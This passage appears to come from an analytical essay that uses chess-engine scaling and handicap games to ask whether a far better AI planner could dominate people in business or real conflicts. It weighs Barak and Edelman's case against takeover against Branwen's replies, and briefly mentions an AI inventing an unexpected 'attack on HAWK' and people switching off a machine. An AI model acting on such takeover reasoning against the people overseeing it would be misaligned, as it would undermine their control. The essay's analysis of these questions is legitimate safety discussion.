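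One baseline for comparison is the gain from picking the best of many independent attempts. If one player makes ten times as many attempts as another of equal ability, the best attempt will be that player's 10 times out of 11. This is a lead of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in attempts, or 120 per doubling. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this rate as its reference for AI agents. Komodo exceeded the rate for two doublings and then fell below it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) suggests that programs playing the board game Hex may in effect draw on pools of strategies proportional to their computing power, and that the program with the better strategy wins.

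Part of the slowdown occurs because play can't get better than perfect. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that Elo in Connect Four and Pentago rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power until the programs reached perfect play. After that, extra computing power can't improve results against another perfect player, though it can still help against fallible ones, as Joshi's results at queen odds show.

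Better judgement can also replace a lot of search. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Leela played at a rating above 2200 without looking ahead. At high search levels, a version of Stockfish that judged positions with a neural network needed to search only a sixteenth as many positions to match the version without one. The network took about twice as long per position, so using it was equivalent to having roughly eight times the computing power.

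### Long-term plans in a messy world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that better planning matters much less in long-term affairs than in chess. They distinguish work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or software, from strategies whose results take years to appear. They expect a much better planner to gain little from an elaborate ten-year strategy, because even the best long-range forecasts do no better than a simple rule of thumb.

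They also object to comparing an AI system with unaided people. Suppose one company has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and another is run entirely by AI. The first company can use AI wherever results are easy to check, so the second has an advantage only if an AI executive is much better at long-term strategy. If it isn't, people with short-horizon AI tools may be able to compete. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the human executive can benefit from advice that no human would have thought of.

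As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores for Swedish men entering the army. Chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, although the executives earned about three times as much. This fits the idea that processing information quickly matters less in leadership. But companies also choose executives for other qualities, and the scores cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about what a far better planner could do.

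One reader also objected to the essay's division of jobs, arguing that scientists follow long programmes too. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later made it work. Another reader pointed out that an AI system would need to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, while the essay's conclusion requires that none exists.

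Correspondence chess gives Barak and Edelman some support. People who follow strong programs can draw with almost anyone, so a superhuman opponent with no handicap might have little advantage over them. But the people contribute less and less. Barak and Edelman note that tournaments for teams of humans and programs seem to have died out after AlphaZero, presumably because the humans had become unnecessary. If the same happened in business, humans might stay in charge of companies only by doing whatever their tools recommended.

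### Small edges and easier problems

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a related argument, which starts from the difficulty of computation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most important problems become enormously harder as they grow.
2. Any agent can therefore solve only small versions of them.
3. The best agent can solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals.
4. Slightly larger solutions bring slightly larger rewards.
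5. Those rewards make little difference in the long run.

Branwen thinks each step is doubtful or false. The first step usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* replies that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to typical problems. This is fair, but it means we have to look at the particular problem and can't rule out large gains in advance.

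An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow markings on the floor, and a car that sees worse than a human driver can carry laser sensors. The same approach helps with unpredictable events. Branwen quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A company that can't predict demand, for example, might sign customers to long contracts.

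Small advantages can also add up. Branwen calculates that a chess program expected to score 94% against Carlsen in each game would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, assuming no draws. Even a 55% chance of winning each round gives an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. But these figures hold only if the rounds are independent and the advantage lasts. If one unpredictable event decides everything, the better planner has only a 55% chance of winning.

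Barak and Edelman could accept this and reply that people with AI tools would have the same advantage in each round. The disagreement would then be about whether people can use those tools quickly and well enough, and whether someone has to trust a long plan before its benefits appear. Chess can't settle that, because a program can carry out its whole plan without anyone's approval.

### From chess to open situations

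Leela's results should transfer to other contests in which the side with more resources has to make many difficult decisions in little time. In those contests, a large head start isn't safe if a few mistakes can lose it. The results also suggest that the side with more resources can defend itself by taking more time or simplifying the situation. People beat Leela by exchanging pieces, and a company facing a cleverer rival might similarly close the parts of its business that it can't defend.

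The size of a chess handicap doesn't transfer to real conflicts, because nobody knows how many factories or soldiers correspond to a rook. The rules of chess also keep both sides from adding pieces, and both know every legal move and can't invent new ones. In an open situation, a planner can invent moves that its opponent hasn't considered, as Claude did with the attack on HAWK, so better thinking can achieve more there than in chess.

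But people in a real conflict can invent moves too, such as getting help, changing the rules or switching off a machine, which chess players can't do in the middle of a game. An AI system also can't practise a real conflict the way Leela practised chess, with accurate rules, a full view of the board and a fresh start after every defeat. Even with that practice, Leela lost five of the 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem. That risk of losing matters much more to a planner that gets only one attempt.
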